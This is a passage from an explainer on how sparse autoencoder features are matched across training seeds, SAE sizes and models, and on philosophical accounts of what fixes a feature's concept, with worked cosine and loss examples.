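The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Two training runs almost never produce exactly the same vector, so researchers accept any pair above a threshold, often 0.7. That allows an angle of up to 46°, which is stricter than it sounds because most directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. Among 16,384 random directions in the 768-dimensional state of GPT-2, the one closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with it.

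Similarity scores still need to be compared with chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when computing power is limited, an SAE's reconstruction can seem to have converged while the similarity between features learned from different seeds is within 1.5% of what random directions would give.

An SAE's features also come in no particular order, so a researcher has to find each one's counterpart. Suppose one SAE has features G, C and D (for messages about deliveries), another has X, Y and Z, and the cosines are as follows:

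| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour pairs both C and D with Y. One-to-one matching uses each of X, Y and Z once and selects the pairing with the highest total. Pairing G with X, C with Y and D with Z gives 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.30 = 2.15. Pairing G with X, C with Z and D with Y gives 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.80 = 2.35, the highest of the six possible totals. At a threshold of 0.7, G and D then have counterparts and C has none, even though Y is closer to C than to D. Thousands of features have far too many possible pairings to list, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best one efficiently.

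### Different seeds, different features

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) compared SAEs that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their seeds. The features were matched twice, once by decoder directions and once by encoder vectors. A feature counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine above 0.7 in each. Only 30% of features were shared for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Using nearest neighbours instead made almost no difference, so conflicts like the one over Y seem to be rare.

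Paulo and Belrose explicitly assume that matched features refer to a shared concept, even one that makes no sense to a person. The automatic labels of close matches support this assumption. In one pair with a cosine similarity of 0.97, both labels described adverbs of frequency, such as "often".

Some of the features without a counterpart were still meaningful. One had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which predicted its activity well, but the feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to fragments of longer words. Even across SAEs trained with nine different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's internal states, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

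Very small SAEs agree much better. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained an SAE with only 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into broad types. They retrained it from five seeds and compared every pair of runs. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) had a match with cosine similarity above 0.7. Unlike Paulo and Belrose, they didn't require two matchings to agree. This looser rule probably explains little of the gap, because when Paulo and Belrose's matchings disagreed, the cosines were usually low anyway.

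The size of the SAE matters more. An SAE with fifteen features has to cover the largest differences between sentences, and there are probably few good ways to do that. A large SAE can divide the same material in many ways that work about equally well. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, produced this effect with artificial data built from 80 known directions. SAEs with 160 features recovered the known directions well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but the average cosine between features from two runs was only 0.77. Several learned features could match the same true direction, and different runs settled on different ones.

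Large SAEs also have room for rarer features, which are harder to reproduce. Song and colleagues found that matched features in a top-k SAE for Pythia 160M had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 if they were active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 if they were in the most active group.

### The same space with different axes

A feature can lack a counterpart even though the other SAE covers the same part of the internal state. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other has three along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The features within each set are at right angles to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is higher than 2/3, so at a threshold of 0.7 none of the features has a counterpart.

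Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that something like this happens in practice. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature had a counterpart in the others. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. But the unstable features in different SAEs spanned approximately the same space. Some overlap would occur by chance, because these spaces are large, with an effective dimension of around 60% of the full state's. The mechanism also produced instability in an artificial example. When 20 of 100 known directions lay in a single plane, SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

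A defender of the geometric view could therefore say that some concepts correspond to a whole subspace. Two SAEs might then represent the same group of concepts without sharing any feature. This would explain some failed matches, but the defender would have to give up the rule of one direction per concept.

The stability of directions also provides information that labels can lack. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, yet automatic labels for the features could still score highly.

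### SAEs of different sizes

If directions identify a model's concepts, a larger SAE should contain the directions of a smaller one, plus some that the smaller one missed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs approach a "canonical" set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of features that don't break down into simpler ones. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

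They first compared each feature in a larger SAE with its nearest neighbour in a smaller one. They called a feature novel if the cosine was below a threshold, and adding novel features to the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction. For example, the 1,536-feature SAE had a feature for "make sure", whose nearest neighbours in the 768-feature SAE had cosines of only about 0.3. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close neighbour, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. Adding features above the threshold usually made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already represented much of the same information. These features had to replace existing ones instead.

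Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after exploring the data. Whether two features count as the same therefore depends partly on a threshold that varies between models.

They then looked for simpler parts by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt the direction of an "Albert Einstein" feature from parts that included science, famous people and German. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the feature's own label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

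Like matching by overlapping activation sets, matching by a cosine threshold is not transitive, as compound features show. Leask and colleagues give the example of a small SAE with separate features for colours and shapes, and a larger one with a feature for each combination, such as "blue square". If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and "blue square" lies halfway between them, its cosine with each is 1/√2, or about 0.71. At a threshold of 0.7, "blue square" matches both "blue" and "square", but those two don't match each other.

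### Consistency as a research target

Song and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the differences between seeds. In a May 2025 position paper, an earlier version of their study, they argued that researchers should prioritize consistent features and report how closely independent runs agree. Otherwise, labels for one SAE's features are hard to reuse for the next, and other researchers can't tell whether a published feature depends on one particular random seed.

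Their proposed score is the average absolute cosine over the n matched pairs:

(1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

Top-k SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on Pythia 160M, scored about 0.80. This doesn't contradict the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for the same model, because the 0.80 is an average, while the 42% is the share of features above a threshold. Song and colleagues also used SAEs half the size of Paulo and Belrose's and chose the training settings that gave the highest score.

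They also offer a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose that two SAEs reconstruct every state exactly from k features, that no two different combinations of k features give the same state, and that the data are varied enough. Then the two SAEs must have the same feature directions, apart from order and scale. Real SAEs don't reconstruct states exactly, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

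Matched features with more similar directions also tended to have more similar labels. A language model rated the similarity of each pair's labels from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58, which made up 83% of all pairs, and 1.7 for the pairs with the lowest cosines. Each average comes from only 20 pairs.

Studies disagree about which kinds of SAE learn the most consistent features. Song and colleagues found that top-k designs were the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also found 81% of features stable in a ReLU SAE and 52% in a top-k SAE with about as many active features, but the ReLU SAE's reconstructions were worse.

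Song and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect consistency wouldn't show that the features are the right ones. If the training penalty favours compound features, every seed might learn "blue square" and none might learn "blue". The absolute value in the score is also questionable as a test of sameness, because it counts a direction and its exact opposite as a perfect match, even though steering with them would push the model's state in opposite ways. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value too.

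### Directions in different models

Two models don't share an internal space, so the cosine between their features may be meaningless or impossible to compute. It can't be computed between features of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, for example, because the first model's state has 2,304 numbers and the second's has 3,584. Even when the sizes match, the cosine can be misleading. Suppose one model represents German as (1, 0) and complaints as (0, 1), while another has the same arrangement rotated by 90°, with German as (0, 1) and complaints as (−1, 0). The second model's German feature would then have a cosine of 1 with the first model's complaint feature.

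A researcher can learn a map from one space to the other, but needs separate evidence about which states or features correspond. The map also has to work on new pairs. A linear map from a 2,304-dimensional space can send 2,304 independent directions to any targets, so a perfect fit on those pairs would not be evidence that they correspond.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models, which had to split it into the same tokens, and paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated best with its own. They removed pairs that mainly responded to things like punctuation, pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This usually left 10% to 30% of the pairs.

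They then compared the arrangement of the paired directions, using measures that ignore rotation. One of these, SVCCA, finds the main dimensions of each set and measures how well a linear transformation can line them up. It gave 0.70 for a middle layer of each of the two Gemma models, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A second measure, which compares the distances between features within each model, gave only 0.195, though random pairs gave almost zero.

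These results support a limited kind of universality, in which some features have similar relations to each other in different models. They don't cover the features that the filters removed. They also don't come from geometry alone, since Lan and colleagues had to use activations to decide which features to compare.

### What a direction leaves out

A decoder direction specifies what a feature adds to the internal state, but not when the feature adds it. On this view, the two determiner features would count as one concept because they have nearly the same direction, even though they activate in different contexts.

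Li (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using copies of SAEs for image models. Li shuffled the encoder vectors among the features but left every decoder direction in place. Each feature's decoder direction still had a cosine of 1 with its counterpart's, but no pair passed a test of whether ablating the two features had similar effects. With real SAEs from different seeds, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the SAE's size.

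Li's formula for the difference between what two features add to a layer shows why. Relative to the first feature's contribution, the squared difference is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of their directions, ρ is the cosine of their activation patterns, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and strengths are the same, this reduces to 2 − 2ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the difference is as large as the first feature's whole contribution.

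A feature's direction can still be good evidence about its activation. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of stable features and those of their closest matches in direction across seeds in a small Pythia model. For the second-closest direction, the median was at most 0.03. All the runs used the same data order, which probably made matching easier.

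A stricter version of the view would also require the features to have the same encoder vector and offset. In a ReLU SAE, two such features would pass every test based on activations or effects. In a top-k SAE, competition from other features could still make them differ. If researchers accept a cosine of 0.7 instead of requiring identical directions, the features may differ in activation, effect or both, so researchers have to test for each.

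## What else could fix a feature's concept, and whether anything does

Some properties coincide on every possible input. Any closed figure with straight sides has as many angles as sides, so every triangle (a figure with three angles) is also a trilateral (a figure with three sides). We can describe an animal with a heart but no kidneys, whereas no conceivable drawing is a triangle without being a trilateral. A feature for triangles and a feature for trilaterals would therefore activate identically on every input. If they still stand for different concepts, something other than their activations must distinguish them.

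### Counting angles and counting sides

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), a concept is hyperintensional if it distinguishes between necessarily equivalent contents. Belief seems to be hyperintensional. In an example from the encyclopedia, people are more inclined to expect a good outcome when they hear of a 40% chance of succeeding than when they hear of a 60% chance of failing, although the two are equivalent.

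Language models can easily make such distinctions because their input is the wording itself. The two descriptions are different texts, so a feature can be active on one and inactive on the other, just as it can with the words "triangle" and "trilateral". Such distinctions are harder to make with pictures, since every picture of a triangle is a picture of a trilateral.

Sober (1982), in *Why Logically Equivalent Predicates May Pick out Different Properties*, argued that being a triangle and being a trilateral are different properties, even though every triangle is a trilateral and vice versa. Marshall (2022), in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, sets out the argument, which concerns a machine that sorts pieces of wire using two detectors in a row. The first lets through only closed figures with straight sides, and the second lets through only those with three angles. Every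 wire that passes both detectors is therefore both a triangle and a trilateral. But Sober holds that it gets through because it is a triangle and not because it is a trilateral, since no part of the machine responds to the number of sides. If the two properties differ in what they cause, they can't be the same property.

The second detector really does respond to angles. By itself, it would let through an open figure with four sides and three angles, such as a triangle with a gap in one side, where the gap splits that side into two segments. Suppose that one feature in an image network is active on drawings with exactly three angles, and a feature in another network is active on drawings with exactly three straight segments:

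| Drawing | Segments | Angles | Angle feature | Segment feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | active | active |
| Square | 4 | 4 | inactive | inactive |
| Triangle with a gap in one side | 4 | 3 | active | inactive |
| Triangle with a gap at one corner | 3 | 2 | inactive | active |

These features agree on closed figures but differ on figures with either gap, if the gap is wide enough that the networks don't treat it as a smudge. Distinguishing them doesn't require a hyperintensional distinction. If features must also agree outside the dataset to stand for the same concept, these stand for different concepts, as long as open drawings are admissible.

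Now suppose each network also checks whether the figure is closed, as Sober's machine does, and combines the result with its count in a final feature. Both final features are inactive on the gapped triangles, so they agree on every drawing. To find the difference, a researcher would have to disable the check in both networks and try the gapped triangles again.

Sober's argument may not show that the final features stand for different concepts, since Marshall argues that it doesn't establish a difference even for the machine. Once a wire has reached the second detector, its three angles get it through. The fact that it is closed no longer matters, just as its color doesn't. Before that, being closed and having three angles together cause the output, but it doesn't follow that a single combined property, being a triangle, causes it. If a property instead counts as a cause whenever the wire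 would not have come out without it, then being a triangle is a cause, but so is being a trilateral. Marshall finds no way to count only one of them as a cause without already assuming that they differ.

Whether triangles and trilaterals are one property makes little difference to labelling, because either way the two networks have parts that respond differently to open drawings. "Triangle" and "trilateral" are both correct labels for either final feature if a label is meant only to describe which inputs activate it. If the label is also meant to describe how the network arrives at the activation, "trilateral" is wrong for the network that counts angles.

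### Links to other concepts

On the inferential view, a concept's meaning includes its links to other concepts. Someone who learns that an animal has a heart can infer that it has circulating blood, and someone who learns that it has kidneys can infer that it produces urine. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) applies this idea to networks. A network's activations can show that it has a concept's extension, but to have the concept's meaning, the network must also represent some of these links, such as that cats are animals and usually have fur.

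Räz thinks networks learn some of these links. For example, Bau and colleagues later found that a network trained to recognise scenes had learned to detect planes, although its training labels were categories such as "airfield" and "hangar". Räz takes such findings as evidence that networks acquire more than extensions.

On this view, G and C could be different concepts even if they agreed on every message. C might make features for refunds and broken goods more active in later layers, while G did the same for features for German grammar. This resembles the functional view, except that it counts effects on the model's other features as well as on its output. However, the links identify C as "complaint" only if someone already knows that the other features stand for refunds and broken goods. If an analyst labelled those features from the same ten messages, the links add little. *Propositional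 Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* notes that theories based on use, which include inferential ones, often fail to settle which of several contents a state has. Theories based on what a state carries information about do well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy.

Räz mainly objects that researchers specify or recognise concepts through small sets of examples, which underdetermine meaning. In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the user provides examples of a concept and random counterexamples. The method trains a probe on the network's internal states to tell the two groups apart, and takes the probe's direction as the concept's direction. TCAV lets the user choose any concept, whereas network dissection picks the best match from a fixed list that may not include the right one. But if the company gave messages 1 to 5 as examples of complaints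 and the rest as counterexamples, the resulting direction would separate German from English just as well.

One remedy is to combine methods that are likely to fail in different ways. Räz suggests pairing TCAV with feature visualization, which constructs an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. Visualization can fail when its search for the image gets stuck, but TCAV involves no such search, so agreement between the two should be some evidence that they are right. Räz acknowledges that the combination is only as good as the methods in it. The methods also need different data, because methods that all rely on the company's ten messages could agree on "complaint" when the feature responds to German.

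Räz's other proposal is to build synthetic datasets with labels for intermediate concepts, such as the body parts and textures in a picture of an animal. The company could generate messages labelled for language, tone, product and whether they complain. The extra labels won't separate G from C unless the generator varies language and complaint independently, so that some complaints are in English. Räz considers choosing which intermediate concepts to label one of the main challenges, since there is no principled system for it yet. A property that nobody thought to label could still accompany complaints throughout the dataset.

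### What training rewarded

Suppose that C is also active on a few sincere thank-you notes that happen to sound sarcastic. We could say that C stands for complaints and is sometimes wrong, or that it stands for "complaint or sarcastic-sounding thanks" and is never wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains it with a mental state caused by dogs and also by a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse in poor light", and mistakes become impossible. The "Olympic athletes" feature had the reverse problem because it was inactive on a sentence that seemed to fit.

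Teleosemantic theories, which Landau and Keren associate with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, solve the problem by appealing to function. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. Similarly, if a state helped an animal's ancestors respond to dogs, it represents dogs even when a horse causes it, and the mistake is a kind of malfunction.

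Networks did not evolve, so the theory needs some other source of functions. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact copy of a person. On the classical version of the theory, this "Swampman" would have no thoughts about anything, because it would have no history. Nicholas Shea accepts that its states would have no settled content at first. But in Shea's account, as Landau and Keren describe it, they could acquire content once Swampman learned from feedback and developed stable, successful patterns of behaviour. Functions can come from learning or design as well as evolution, and a state's function depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it. Training a network plausibly counts as such learning, since it adjusts the weights to reduce errors.

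It's less clear what training selects for when two properties always occur together. Suppose that all the German messages in the training data were complaints and all the English ones were praise. The training loss is a sum over examples,

L(θ) = ℓ(x₁, θ) + ℓ(x₂, θ) + … + ℓ(xₙ, θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights and ℓ measures the error on one example. If one setting of the weights makes a feature track German and another makes it track complaints, but both produce the same outputs on all n examples, then L is the same for both. The loss gives training no reason to prefer either. Something else may still tip the balance, such as the random starting weights or the fact that a few common words are enough to recognise German. But that explains how the feature came about and not what it was useful for.

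A defender of teleosemantics can ask why the feature's activity reduced the loss. C makes an apology more probable, which improved predictions because the company's replies in the training data apologized to customers who had complained. If the same customers had written in German to praise the company, it would have thanked them, and promoting an apology would have increased the loss. So C was useful because the messages were complaints, not because they were in German. G makes German words more probable, which was useful because the company answered German messages in German. Teleosemantics can therefore give G and C different concepts even if the two properties coincided throughout training. This distinction depends on facts about how people write replies, which the training examples alone don't settle.

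The result is harder to accept for a feature whose activations and effects don't match. Suppose a feature H is active on German messages about any topic and makes an apology more probable. By the same reasoning, its function is to indicate complaints, and it malfunctions on every German thank-you note. "Complaint" would then be the right label for H, although "German" predicts its activations perfectly. The label "complaint" would help explain why training produced H, but it would mislead anyone who used H to sort mail.

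The appeal to function also leaves choices open. C's function might be to track complaints or to track phrases typical of complaints, and either would explain the lower loss. Landau and Keren describe the same difficulty for the dog, since the light it reflects and the image on the retina also cause the mental state.

SAE features raise a further complication because they have two training histories. The network's training rewarded accurate predictions, whereas the SAE's rewarded accurate reconstruction with few active features. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives an example of absorption, in which an SAE has a separate feature for the name "Lily" and its feature for women's names comes to exclude "Lily". This exception reduces the number of active features, but it may serve no function in the network. The SAE feature and the corresponding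 direction in the network could therefore have different functions.

If history fixes content, two networks with identical weights could have features with different concepts, and no test on the networks would reveal the difference. Externalism, the view that content depends on surroundings, has a similar consequence. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a person on Earth uses "water" for H₂O, while an exact counterpart on another planet uses it for a different liquid that looks and behaves the same. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a description that fits both, such as "the clear liquid around here", is usually enough for interpretability. Most feature labels are already about this specific.

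Landau and Keren criticize the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models come to represent things similarly because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence for it is kernel alignment, which measures whether pairs of inputs that have similar internal states in one model also have similar states in another. Kernel alignment doesn't show what those states represent. If two models both put messages 1 to 5 close together and far from the others, they align well on this file whether both track German, both track complaints, or one tracks each. Landau and Keren also cite a follow-up study by Gröger and colleagues, which found that much of the reported alignment disappeared after correcting for chance similarities that become more common as models grow.

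### Whether a concept depends on its neighbours

If links to other concepts matter, perhaps a feature has its concept only as part of a whole system. Räz illustrates this with a study by Zaslavsky and colleagues, who compared how languages divide up the same chart of colours. The boundaries between colours fall in different places in languages with more colour words, so a new word doesn't simply take a piece out of one old category. Räz suggests that a network's concepts may similarly form together, as the network is trained to predict well with limited capacity. Räz admits that the analogy is imperfect, since colour categories exclude one another and don't form a hierarchy.

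Grindrod argues that language models embody a more specific form of holism about meaning, without claiming that it is true of human language. On this view, a word's meaning in a model consists in how close it is to other words. Two models capture a word similarly to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both.

Grindrod is unconvinced by a rival picture that SAE features seem to support, in which "king" is a sum of features such as masculine, royal and leader. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips will be interchangeable, and one can rebuild the words from them, but the strips aren't parts of the words' meanings. So an SAE's ability to rebuild a model's internal states from features doesn't show that the features are basic units of meaning.

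The features don't look like basic units either. A random sample from Gemma 2 2B included features for salt, roofing materials, air conditioning and the keyword "namespace" in computer code. Grindrod also used an SAE for a one-layer model to examine the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, chosen because only four features contributed noticeably. The strongest, at 45% of its maximum activation, was for forms of "grow". The others, at 8% to 15%, were for "-ing" endings, words that often precede "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. The strongest feature supplies nearly all of the word's core meaning, which leaves little for the others to add. Fodor raised a related puzzle about definitions. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, that remainder should be a possible meaning too, but it's hard to say what it would be. In a model, one can always subtract one direction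 from another, but the result may not mean anything.

Grindrod therefore treats features and words alike, as nodes in a single network of similar meanings. G and C would then be different concepts if they had different neighbours, such as "Austrian" for G and "refund" for C. This criterion has the advantage of working across two models that don't share an internal space, provided researchers can tell which neighbours correspond. They can use words to match them, because "refund" is the same word in both models.

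But lists of neighbours will rarely match exactly, so the criterion gives degrees of similarity, and similarity isn't transitive. Related concepts can also share most of their neighbours. "Heart" and "kidney" are probably both close to "organ", "blood" and "transplant", so a short list might not distinguish them.

Another difficulty, which Grindrod raises, is that a network of meanings needs separate nodes, but there are infinitely many directions between any two. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, so the space of meanings is probably discrete, at least in part. This is plausible for that pair, but "blue square" can lie exactly halfway between "blue" and "square", so we have to test case by case whether a direction between two features means anything.

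### Quine's indeterminacy

All these proposals assume that there is a right answer. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine argued that some questions about meaning don't have one. A linguist visits a community whose language nobody has translated, and hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part". Pointing at a rabbit can't decide between these, since anyone pointing at a rabbit is also pointing at an undetached rabbit part. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first need to translate "the same as", and could adjust that translation to fit either meaning of "gavagai". In Quine's view, nothing makes one translation right and the other wrong, so more evidence wouldn't settle the question.

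Räz finds a version of this problem in image networks. A neuron that seems to detect planes may instead respond to shiny tubes with horizontal bars, and the same region of the picture would activate it either way. This is a danger for anyone who labels neurons, but it is a weaker problem than Quine's because some pictures fit only one of the descriptions. A few pictures of things like steel pipes behind railings or matt black gliders would show which description fits the neuron better.

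The real counterpart of Quine's example is the choice between "plane" and "undetached plane part", since any picture that shows one shows the other. Researchers have more evidence than Quine's linguist did. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* contrasts Davidson, who wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, with David Lewis, who allowed all the physical facts about the person. Researchers are close to Lewis's position because they know nearly everything about what an AI system computes. This helps with pairs such as angles and sides, where the computations differ. A researcher could also check whether a model uses the feature to answer "How many planes are there?" But Quine could reinterpret the counting too, just as he could reinterpret "the same as", and it's hard to think of a fact about the weights that would rule this out.

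This may be the strongest case for the view that nothing fixes a feature's concept, but its practical consequences are slight. If two interpretations agree on every activation and every effect, people who rely on the feature will predict equally well with either. The argument also applies to human words, so it gives no reason to think that a feature's concept is less fixed than the meaning of its label. And it doesn't show that "German" and "complaint" are equally good interpretations of a feature, since a complaint in English distinguishes the two.

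### Whether models contain a definite list of features

The strong feature hypothesis, which some work on SAEs seems to assume, is also open to doubt. It holds that everything a model computes breaks down into directions, each standing for one concept that people can understand on its own. Williams and colleagues point to phrases such as "ground truth network features", which suggest that there is a single correct list of features.

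Some researchers doubt this because a network may have parts that stand for nothing in its input. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, but the counter matches no property of the data the program receives. If a network had such a counter, the inputs that activate it might have nothing obvious in common. This is a good objection to labelling every feature from its inputs, but the counter could still have a concept, since "repeats remaining" would be a good label once someone had worked out the computation. Another worry is that a model can act on knowledge that no single part represents. A chess program that picks a move by searching thousands of continuations may have no component for the reason the move is good. A list of features would then be incomplete, but the features on it could still have definite concepts.

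The more serious problem is that different lists of features can describe the same internal states equally well. Suppose a model represents German by the direction u and complaints by the direction v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. Its state is u for German praise, v for an English complaint, u + v for a German complaint and 0 for English praise. An SAE with two features, in directions u and v, can reconstruct all four states exactly. So can an SAE with a third feature in direction (u + v)/√2, if that feature is active only on German complaints and the other two are inactive there.

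The usual training penalty is lower for the second SAE. On a German complaint, the first SAE has two activations of 1, which add up to 2, while the second has a single activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalties are the same on other kinds of message. But in the second SAE, the feature with direction u is no longer active on messages 1 to 5, so its correct label would be "German, except in complaints". The model is the same in both cases, so it is unclear whether it has two concepts or three.

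The rest of the network may help answer this. If later layers use u alone to set the language of every reply, the list with two features gives a simpler account of what the model does. If they treat German complaints as a special case, for example by mentioning an office in Vienna, the third feature has its own role. A model could do both, and then the choice of list seems to depend on what one wants to explain.

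Pluralists draw that conclusion. Williams and colleagues note that biologists study organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the real one. They suggest judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. When a larger SAE splits one feature into several, neither SAE has to be wrong. A pluralist can likewise count two features as one concept for steering a model and as two for monitoring it.

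The comparison with biology supports only part of this. Descriptions of cells and of organs fit together because organs consist of cells. The two-feature and three-feature lists are at the same level, and they differ on whether a feature with direction u is active on message 1. Each list is correct about its own SAE, so they don't contradict each other, but we can't simply apply a label from one SAE to the other.

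Pluralism also doesn't make every answer acceptable. Once an analyst has chosen a purpose, and with it a test and a range of inputs, it is a matter of fact whether two features pass that test. The analyst has to make these choices before seeing the results, as with the choice of a domain.

### Definite activations and uncertain labels

Once the network, the SAE and the way of processing the input are fixed, a feature has a definite activation on every input. These doubts are about a separate claim, that exactly one human concept matches those activations, which can be false even though the activations are definite.

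Concepts can be vague, as Carnap described. G might have an activation of exactly 0.4 on a message that begins in German and ends in English, but it is unclear whether the message counts as German. A feature could also follow a definite rule that matches no human concept. Räz allows for this when discussing internal states whose content people may be unable to grasp.

The opposite inference fails too. Exact activations don't imply that there is exactly one correct label, as "triangle" and "trilateral" show.

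Two features can therefore be definitely different even if neither has a definite concept, since a single input that activates only one of them is enough to distinguish them. Many labels are also clearly wrong even when the feature's concept is uncertain. If C is active on English complaints of every kind and inactive on German praise, people can still argue about whether it stands for complaints or for the phrases that complainers use, but "German" is no longer a candidate.

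## Whether properties that always occur together can be separated

The views first differ on properties that always occur together in the data. In the company's file, for example, the messages in German are the same ones that complain. On the extensional view, being in German and complaining are one concept in that file, while on the other views they can be two. But an SAE that learned its features from messages like these would probably have only one feature for both properties, so there would be no second feature to compare it with.

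Whether the properties can be separated depends on where they coincide. If they coincide only in the probing dataset, the SAE may have learned separate features from other text, in which case a dataset where the properties occur separately will distinguish them. If they coincide in the SAE's training data, the SAE can merge them even if the network represents them separately. If they coincided throughout the network's own training, separating them may never have reduced the network's training loss.

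### Why training merges them

Suppose the network represents German by adding the direction d₁ with strength a, and represents complaints by adding d₂ with a strength that is always r times as large. Together they contribute

a·d₁ + r·a·d₂ = a(d₁ + r·d₂)

The sum a·d₁ + a·r·d₂ equals a(d₁ + r·d₂), which has a single direction, so one feature can rebuild the state as well as two. The sparsity penalty favours the single feature. If d₁ and d₂ have length 1 and are at right angles, d₁ + r·d₂ has length √(1 + r²). Decoder directions have length 1, so the merged feature must have an activation of a√(1 + r²). The separate activations sum to a(1 + r), which is larger for every positive r. With r = 1, merging reduces the penalized total from 2a to about 1.41a. A top-k SAE has no such penalty, but merging frees one of its k places for another feature.

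*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares the problem to building a small vocabulary. Someone who only sees trees and sidewalks together could save a word by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree by itself, they would need two words, such as "sidewalktree nosidewalk", instead of just "tree". Separate words become worthwhile once trees and sidewalks also appear alone.

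When two properties always occur together in an SAE's training data, the SAE therefore usually learns one feature with two defensible labels. On the company's file, the merged feature has the activation set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which fits "German" and "complaint" equally well. Its direction lies between d₁ and d₂, and steering with it would make the reply both German and apologetic.

Even new messages may not reveal a single correct label. If the merged feature's encoder vector matches the feature's own direction and has no offset, German praise and English complaints will each activate the feature at 0.71, half its activation on a German complaint. "German or complaint" would then fit best. If the encoder vector is twice as long and the offset is −1.41, activation on German complaints is unchanged, but the feature is inactive on the other two kinds of message, so "German complaint" fits best.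 Both versions have the same loss on data in which the properties always occur together.

The derivation requires a constant ratio between the two strengths. If the activation sets match but the strengths vary independently, the states spread over the plane between d₁ and d₂, and no single direction can reconstruct them all. On message 4, for example, G has an activation of 0.9 and C only 0.3. A merged feature halfway between them leaves a squared error of (0.9 − 0.3)²/2 = 0.18, a fifth of the squared length of their combined contribution, while separate features leave no error. One such message may not be enough to prevent a merger, however. If both strengths are 0.9 on the other four complaints, merging still gives the lower total loss once the penalty weight λ is above about 0.08.

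### How many exceptions it takes

Exceptions also make merging more costly. Suppose that λ is 0.1, that each property has strength 1 when present, and that a fraction ε of the inputs with either property have only one of them. On these exceptions, the merged feature can do no better than an activation of 0.71 with a squared error of 0.5. The average losses are then approximately:

| Features in the SAE | Average loss |
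|---|---|
| Merged feature only | 0.141 + 0.429ε |
| One feature per property | 0.2 − 0.1ε |
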